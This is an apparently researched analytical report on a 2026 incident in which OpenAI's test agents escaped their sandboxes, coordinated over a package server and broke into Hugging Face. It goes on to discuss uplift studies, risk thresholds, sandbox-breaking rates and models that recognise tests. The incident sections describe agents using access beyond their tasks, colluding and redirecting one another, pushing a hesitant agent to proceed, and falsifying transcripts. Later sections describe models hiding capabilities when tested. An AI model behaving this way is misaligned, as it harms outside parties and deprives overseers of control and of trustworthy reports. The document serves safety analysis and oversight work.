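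## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about judging weaknesses one at a time?

Triage criteria and bounty rules mostly treat flaws one at a time. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing combined several weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed parts of the agents' activity in May and June and shut down a compromised server in early July, but each time the work continued.

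This section treats the agents as the attacker because they overstepped their tasks and no outside attacker took part. They changed what other agents were working towards, so the incident is also an example of capability conversion.

### What the agents were allowed to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran these tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

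Each agent could run code inside a sandbox and install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or contact agents working on other tasks.

The baseline included running commands inside the sandbox, so doing that gave an agent nothing new. The gains to look for are contact with other agents, internet access, control over Artifactory, and code execution on machines outside the sandbox.

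### Signs in May

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. They did not need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the credentials OpenAI had given them for installing software also let them write files.

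By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw both an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not report deciding at that point to stop the training or replace the server.

### The 27 June alert

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

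OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. A hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking, so they may have taken the alert as a normal result. But the agents had permission to attack only the targets in their tasks, and Artifactory wasn't one of them.

The staff probably didn't know about the administrator rights, because OpenAI reports first finding evidence of them on 5 July. They did know that agents in separate runs were in contact and had a route out of their sandboxes. Either the contact or the route out would count as a new capability if compared with the baseline. During the following week, the agents used their administrator rights to run commands on the Artifactory server itself.

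### The shutdown and the restart

The agents sent Artifactory so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found an unauthorized account and other evidence that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed parts of Artifactory, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

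This response was much stronger than the one in June and fixed the flaws the responders had found, but it did not change the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why contact between agents mattered. After the restart, agents had the same kind of tasks and could still use a package server connected to the internet.

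### The intrusion

The new fixes worked only briefly. Three outside researchers, two from the AI testing organization METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In the main set of transcripts they studied, the first run began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet again about three hours later. They had a new message board by the end of 8 July.

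On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory instead. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the message board.

From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain increasing access. They ran code on 41 of its servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

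Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures are approximate, partly because the researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the material. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, while OpenAI said no falsification attempt it saw changed the logs used by its graders and monitors.

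When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a group of servers. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

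### How agents redirected one another

OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes of the incident, because they led models away from their assigned goals. To do this, an agent only had to write something on a server that other agents would read, much as the outsiders in the Agentjacking demonstration only had to submit an error report. With that little access, it could gain the labour of many other agents.

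One agent became an important coordinator. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents took on specialized jobs, and some stopped considering whether their work would help with their own task.

Some agents recognized that the attack was not allowed. OpenAI describes one that was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Its recorded reasoning included "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in.

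It is harder to establish how many agents the messages redirected. Many had been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so the messages may have changed their methods more than their aims. The clearest evidence that agents' goals changed is that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An agent interested only in its own score would have had no reason to do that.

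Nobody has published a comparison with the same agents working without the message board, so how much the board contributed is a matter of judgement. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even with much more time. They also found that agents sometimes impersonated one another. An outsider who could write to the board might therefore have been able to give orders too, although there is no sign that anyone did.

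In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the expected answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

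### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

Some of these tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. That is more than the share OpenAI's models had never solved, perhaps because a model can sometimes reach a correct answer another way.

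Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to use the message board. OpenAI had given some of them far more room to reason than its products allow, again to measure the most they could do. It had also trained the research model to be persistent. A persistent agent with an impossible task and a large reasoning budget has a lot of time to look for other approaches.

A security team would not normally receive a report about an unsolvable test question, and would probably pass any such report to whoever maintains the test. Such a question gives an agent no access, but it can still raise $P(h)$, the probability of harm, by making the agent more likely to use whatever access it can find.

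### Did the danger lie in the combination?

OpenAI's main lesson for threat modelling is that agents can combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses ...". Several weaknesses in this incident fit that description.

| Weakness | Judged alone | Combined with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could write files to Artifactory | A minor misuse of storage | Agents in separate runs could share discoveries and give each other work |
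| Artifactory could reach the internet | A normal requirement for a package server | Agents in offline sandboxes had a possible way out |
| Some tasks had no known solution | A problem with the quality of the test | Agents had a reason to keep looking for other routes |
| Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials online | A problem for those users and Hugging Face | Agents that got out had accounts to start from |

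The message board is the best example because the agents wrote to it with rights they already had. A triage team that compared access rights would probably have found no vulnerability. FIRST's scoring system lets an analyst score a chain of flaws together, but the analyst might leave out a permitted action because it isn't a flaw. An attack graph, which maps how one step makes another possible, could include that action.

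A simple calculation shows how much the board could matter. Suppose $n$ agents each have a probability $p$ of finding a way onto the internet. If they work alone, the expected number that get out is $np$. If they can share what they find, one discovery is enough for everyone, and the expected number becomes

$$n\left(1-(1-p)^n\right).$$

If 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet, on average about one gets out when they work alone, and about 632 do when they share what they find on a message board. A message board with no way onto the internet lets none of them out. Someone who judged the two weaknesses separately and added the results would expect one escape instead of 632. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agents search independently and all use whatever any of them finds. Real agents would do worse, but the gap would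 still be large.

OpenAI's lesson also explains why the July repairs failed. Responders closed the routes they knew about, and the agents soon found another through the same server. Fixing one flaw removes little risk if the agents can find another within hours.

The lesson explains the earlier decisions less convincingly. In May, agents that were supposed to be offline had reached the internet, which the sandbox was clearly meant to prevent. In June, agents had a route through the network that nobody had meant to give them. Someone applying the ordinary triage rule to either fact alone would have found a new capability and a broken boundary, and so a reason to stop, even without foreseeing the whole path to Hugging Face.

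### What staff could have known

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Responders could not have known on 7 July that Artifactory contained another undiscovered flaw, that Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, or that agents would target Hugging Face. Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time, and it has found no evidence linking that activity to the July attack.

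People inside the company already knew other facts. One team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, and the responders on 27 June found the message board again. Eight days later, the leaders in charge of the next response didn't know the board existed. This failure to pass on information can be recognized without hindsight.

Some evidence was available, but apparently no one read it. Wijk and colleagues reviewed the transcript of the agent believed to have been the first to gain administrator rights, on 26 June. The transcript also shows the agent discovering a message board, so anyone who read it after the 5 July shutdown could have seen the two problems together. OpenAI already used automatic monitors to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than on research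 runs like these.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to judge fairly. The responders had fixed every route they knew about, and most software teams would have put a repaired server back into service. But OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards and asked the agents using this server to find flaws. The agents had just found a new one in Artifactory, which was good evidence that they might find more, whether or not anyone understood the message board.

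### The effect of the harness

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from an OpenAI product instead of the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research. OpenAI names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear which product the figure describes.

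A claim about how risky a model is therefore means little without a description of its harness. The research setup is the right one for judging whether the July tests were safe to run. A company deciding whether to use Codex should look at the production setup, because using the rate from the research tests would greatly overestimate its risk.

The comparison changed both the harness and the prompt, so it doesn't show which made the difference. Outsiders also can't easily repeat it because, as Forlini points out, OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

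Even a 100-fold reduction might not be enough, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents compromised outside systems, that would be 1,000 agents, and a rate 100 times lower would still leave ten. With a shared message board, one agent's discovery might be enough to let the others out. These rates are invented, because OpenAI gives only the ratio.

The reduction may also disappear if an attacker controls the harness. Someone who already runs code on a developer's machine could remove or replace the product's system prompt. If much of the reduction comes from that prompt, the attacker would gain an agent far more willing to break into other systems. OpenAI's test doesn't measure this, but it suggests that changing an agent's instructions can add more risk than the operating system's permissions would indicate.

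### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began tightening security on its research systems on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the break-in. It first blocked all outbound network access from the sandboxes, then removed Artifactory from the research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had also paused some training of other models for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that one compromised run or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet. It also extended automatic monitoring to all training and testing with tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work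 it monitors.

The company also reversed the default its on-call staff had followed on 27 June. Staff are now expected to pause the run if they receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the monitoring on an incident it had already studied in detail.

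On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task escaped from another restricted environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent reached a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. An ordinary supporting service was the way out, as Artifactory had been in July.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring worked this time, raising an alert within 15 minutes that a person acknowledged three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff had to end the run by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

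OpenAI then began to test its containment as a whole. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new offline training environment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The agents had combined these same capabilities in July, and searching for all of them together is a better check than listing repaired flaws.

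In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a run's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

The faster shutdown addresses the failure in September. It would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff could have asked for the run to stop but advised against stopping it. The stage reviews would not have prevented the July attack either, because the research model was still in the first stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, addresses the problem more directly. It proposes that developers should have to set out structured evidence about the risks before they continue any frontier training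 run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Under such a rule, anyone who wanted to restart a run would have to argue that it was safe and account for everything the agents had already done.

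## How do dangerous-capability evaluations measure uplift over a baseline?

Anyone who argues that an AI model is safe enough to train or release needs a baseline to compare it with. Developers get much of their evidence from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some evaluations measure uplift directly by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. Others measure only what the model can do, so someone still has to estimate how much that adds to attackers' existing capabilities.

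### Six steps for judging marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the term "marginal risk" much of its current meaning in AI policy. The paper studied open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone can then copy the model or remove its safety training, and the developer can't take it back. Critics warned that such models could help people attack computers or make weapons. But an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little risk if the same information is already on the internet.

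Kapoor and colleagues adapted threat modelling from computer security into six steps. One of their examples is using open models to search software for flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from individual hackers to governments.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw that works.
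3. Describe the existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own software first, pay researchers for reports, and use several layers of protection so that one flaw isn't enough.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can use language models too, for example to help existing tools test more of a program.
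6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will pay to use them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk in this case was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused harm. They also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased the risk.

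The fifth step goes beyond the before-and-after comparison used in triage. Defenders may respond to a new capability and remove part of the added risk, so an estimate has to include a forecast of their response.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs another look. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that its Astra model can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without step-by-step human guidance. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' assumption about the balance between attackers and defenders harder to accept without new evidence, though it doesn't directly contradict them because Astra isn't an open model.

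Analysts can also use the six steps with a different baseline, for example by comparing an open model with a closed one, which people can use only through the developer's service. They would then have to examine how well that developer's safeguards work, instead of assuming that closed models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and that it can't cover threats nobody has thought of.

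### What developers compare their models with

Twelve companies have published policies for managing severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Many set capability thresholds, and the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches one.

The table compares thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework (as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* by Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

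| Company and subject | What the model must do to reach the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training | Not stated |
| Anthropic, new types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace scarce experts | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry (High) | Give novices meaningful help | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
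| OpenAI, cybersecurity (High and Critical) | Carry out certain kinds of attack | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Help attackers enough to add severe expected harm | The same attacks without generative AI |
| Amazon, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Give expert-level instruction with "material uplift" | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

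DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on added harm, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching DeepMind's. This could happen if attackers already had other tools nearly as good. OpenAI's approach is easier to test because nobody has to estimate what attackers would have done without the model, but the result doesn't measure uplift.

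Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy listed cyberattacks as a possible danger but left the threshold for later. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities, but the policy doesn't commit it to a particular response.

OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its framework. OpenAI was still using the existing Critical threshold in September, when Astra became the first model to reach it.

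Besides choosing a baseline, developers have to decide how much uplift over it is enough to reach a threshold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers' biological thresholds all require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. These words are ambiguous, so developers have to use their own judgement. Two companies could run the same experiment, get the same result and disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

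The choice of baseline can also determine whether an evaluation finds uplift. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that speed up AI research. Suppose AI tools now do much of that research, and progress continues at its usual pace but would have slowed sharply without them. Progress is then no faster than in earlier years, but much faster than it would have been in the same year without the tools. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that this case would not reach its threshold, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That is reasonable for its purpose, but it means the threshold doesn't measure how much AI contributes to research.

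### How a controlled uplift study works

In a controlled uplift study, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model and ordinary resources such as the internet. The other has only the ordinary resources and serves as the baseline. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts with much more skill than the other.

If $p_M$ is the share of the model group that succeeds and $p_C$ is the share of the other group, the uplift is

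$$\Delta = p_M - p_C.$$

Some researchers report the ratio $p_M/p_C$ instead, which can give a very different impression. An increase from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds two percentage points, while an increase from 50% to 70% multiplies it by 1.4 but adds 20 points. The difference is more useful for estimating marginal risk because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of additional successes.

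Researchers can also compare how long the task takes, but they have to account for people who never finish. If a model helps weaker volunteers finish slowly who would otherwise have failed, an average that includes only finishers could make the model seem to slow people down.

Measured uplift depends heavily on what the control group may use. A model will look more helpful if the control group has only a textbook than if it has a search engine, specialist software and last year's model. Uplift also depends on the volunteers' expertise, since a model that helps a novice may do little for an expert.

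Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. They also warn that information may not be the main obstacle. Someone who has read the right instructions may still fail in the laboratory.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organization Active Site tested practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that represented parts of a more complex biological procedure. Researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet and language models, and chose the main measure, completion of the whole workflow, before the trial began.

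In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is roughly four people against five, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

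A trial of this size can miss an important effect when few people succeed. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_M(1-p_M)}{n_M}+\frac{p_C(1-p_C)}{n_C}},$$

where $n_M$ and $n_C$ are the sizes of the two groups. With about 76 people in each, a rough 95% interval for the effect on completing the workflow runs from −9 to +6 percentage points. The models could therefore have lowered the success rate or nearly doubled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group.

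Active Site also combined the results from the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices like these a very large uplift, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Newer models may help more.

Cybersecurity needs a somewhat different design because an agent can do much of the work itself, whereas a person must do laboratory work by hand. Anterola and colleagues take their evidence of hacking ability from a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They treat the results as a proxy for real attacks, not as a direct estimate of criminals' success. The test measures how far an agent can get, but to measure uplift, researchers would also need to know how far attackers would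 get with only their existing tools.

### What did Claude Mythos Preview add?

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

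Finding a flaw and exploiting it have different baselines. Attackers and defenders already had many tools for finding flaws, so a model could find a large number of them without adding much. Turning a flaw into a working attack often takes more specialized skill, which leaves more room for a model to help. An overall score for hacking ability would not show this difference. It also matters which step limits attackers, because help with exploiting flaws adds little if they have not found any.

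Epoch AI's comparison with the trend also differs from an uplift study. It measures whether a model arrived unusually early, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. If other models keep following the trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level about seven months after it did, and it will no longer be ahead. Attackers will still be able to do harm with such models, and the harm may grow as more people get access.

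### How total risk can grow in small steps

A developer may compare its new model with models that rivals have already released. If an attacker could use a rival's model instead, withholding the new one might prevent little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, total risk can grow large even though no single release appears to add much.

Let $R_0$ be the risk before the first model and $R_k$ the risk after release number $k$. The total increase is the sum of the individual steps:

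$$R_n-R_0=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(R_k-R_{k-1}).$$

If each release increases risk by 10% over the previous level, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. Each developer could accurately report a 10% increase, and nobody would be responsible for reporting the cumulative increase.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies' policies. Several of the companies measured risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warn could let standards weaken across the industry.

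OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a version of this comparison. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make an unannounced race to the bottom less likely, but they don't fully answer the objection, because several adjustments could each seem too small to be meaningful.

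Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its models pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is narrower than marginal risk in Kapoor and colleagues' sense, where the baseline can also be existing technology. A risk that is unavoidable for Anthropic may still be avoidable for society, because governments or an agreement between companies might be able to stop rivals even if a single company can't.

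Anthropic's defence is that one company acting alone might make matters worse. In earlier versions of its policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could be true, but it depends on how much the careful developer's continued work improves safety. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can also make the same argument.

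### Absolute limits and fixed dates

Measuring the absolute level of risk as well is one way to address the problem of small steps. Anthropic's policy requires the company to estimate the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and to acknowledge significant risks even if its own contribution is small. If it considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must also explain that comparison, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public. When the comparison is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

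GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed. That information is useful to governments and the public, but this is a reporting requirement, not an absolute limit.

An absolute limit would set a level of risk that a developer may not exceed, whatever its rivals do. Laws already define part of such a limit, the size of the harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A limit also needs a maximum probability for harm of that size, which developers have been reluctant to give. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies they assessed below 25% on how well they defined the risk they were willing to accept.

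Evaluators can also fix the baseline at a reference date so that later releases can't raise it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the 2025 changes, describes OpenAI's biological threshold in terms of meaningful help compared with earlier tools. OpenAI's reference year is 2021, and Anthropic's is 2023. If ten successive models each add a little uplift, an evaluation of the tenth will still measure the full increase since the reference date.

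A baseline fixed at a past date becomes harder to use as time passes. Researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, since search engines now provide AI-written answers and many web pages discuss what newer models can do. Volunteers also bring skills they have since learned from AI. A fixed date is a good way to measure how much AI has added in total, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much harm withholding one particular model would prevent. That still requires a comparison with what attackers can get elsewhere.

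### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers often compare a new model with the one it replaces. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported one such comparison in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

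For a company that already uses Mythos 5, this suggests that upgrading would reduce risk considerably. A company that has no agent faces a different choice. Without an agent, there is nothing in the sandbox to take the credentials, so its baseline rate is zero and the same result represents an increase:

$$\underbrace{3.1}_{\text{compared with no agent}} = \underbrace{39}_{\text{added by Mythos 5}} - \underbrace{35.9}_{\text{removed by the upgrade}}$$

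All three numbers are percentage points. If the agent would replace a person who sometimes misuses credentials, the company should include that person's behaviour in the baseline too.

The choice of predecessor also affects how large an improvement looks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, so a company switching from it would see almost no change. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If a company that ran 100 tasks with Mythos 5 trusted Mythos 5.2 enough to run 2,000, the expected number of incidents at these rates would rise from 39 to 62.

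These percentages come from a sandbox that Anthropic had made easier to escape, so companies shouldn't expect the same rates in ordinary use. The harness also matters. OpenAI found that a different harness and prompt reduced its agents' attacks on outside systems by as much as 100-fold.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general weakness in such comparisons. When developers have no settled standard of correct behaviour, they often argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, but the existing system may never have been shown to be safe. Mythos 5.2 is much better than Mythos 5 on this test, but whether 3.1% is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach and how much damage it could do.

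### When a model notices the test

A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $w$ of scenarios. If it misbehaves at rate $a$ when suspicious and at rate $u$ otherwise, the measured rate is

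$$r = wa+(1-w)u.$$

A measured misbehaviour rate of 3.1% doesn't show whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The model could misbehave 3.1% of the time whether or not it is suspicious. It could also suspect a test in 80% of scenarios and always behave well in those, but misbehave in 15.5% of the others. These numbers are invented, and voiced suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour.

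A comparison between two models can be skewed if one notices tests more often than the other or reacts to them differently. If the newer model recognizes tests more often, that may account for part of an apparent improvement. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model might instead hide what it can do, which would make uplift look smaller than it is.

Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, checking whether a model behaves differently when it mentions being tested, and monitoring real use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may detect evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. It also describes automatic monitoring of how Anthropic's staff use the models. Monitoring depends less on the model mistaking a test for real use, but it gives the best evidence only after people have started using the model for real work.

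### The attacker's model and the victim's agent

Uplift studies measure how much a model helps an attacker who uses it. Capability conversion also depends on how much an intruder can gain from the victim's own agent. An attacker with no AI model might still gain a lot by redirecting an agent that has access to the victim's files and accounts.

Let $R(a,v)$ be the risk to a company, where $a$ is 1 if the attacker uses a model and 0 if not, and $v$ is 1 if the company runs an agent and 0 if not. Uplift and exposure are then different subtractions:

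$$\text{uplift}=R(1,v)-R(0,v), \qquad \text{exposure}=R(a,1)-R(a,0).$$

An uplift study changes what the attacker has and keeps the victim the same. To measure exposure, researchers would have to keep the attacker the same and compare victims with and without an agent. Uplift and exposure can also reinforce each other, as in this invented example of a company's expected annual losses.

| | Company has no agent | Company runs an agent |
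|---|---|---|
| Attacker has no model | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Attacker uses a model | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The attacker's model adds $10,000 and the company's agent adds $5,000 when each is measured separately from the same starting point, but together they add $30,000. The extra $15,000 might arise because the attacker's model writes false error reports that are especially good at misleading the company's agent. Neither an uplift study on a company without agents nor a test with simple, handwritten attacks would detect this interaction.

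A model can cause high exposure while providing little uplift. In the CARI experiments, attackers usually redirected agents running GPT-5.4-mini. Those agents needed only ordinary skills, such as reading a file and sending it somewhere, and a skilled attacker would gain little from having the same small model. Companies could therefore take on considerable risk by giving a model access to their accounts, even if its developer finds that it is far below every cyber threshold.

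The two risks also call for different safeguards. Blocking requests for help with hacking can reduce uplift, but it may do little for a victim whose agent receives what looks like an ordinary instruction to upload a file. Limiting that agent's permissions reduces exposure but has no effect on an attacker's own model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that an AI system's capabilities depend on the tools and other software connected to it, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature.

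Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings is the published threshold that comes closest to covering exposure. It applies to AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage if someone directed them to, deliberately or by accident. That person could be an intruder who redirects a company's agent. But the threshold covers only sabotage that would substantially raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, so it leaves out most of the harm an intruder could do to an ordinary company.

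Uplift studies also usually end when a volunteer completes the task or runs out of time, so they don't measure whether an attacker could use the victim's agent to falsify records afterwards and stay undetected longer. An attack that succeeds equally often with and without the agent would show no difference in such a study, even if the agent's false reports gave the attacker an extra month inside the network.

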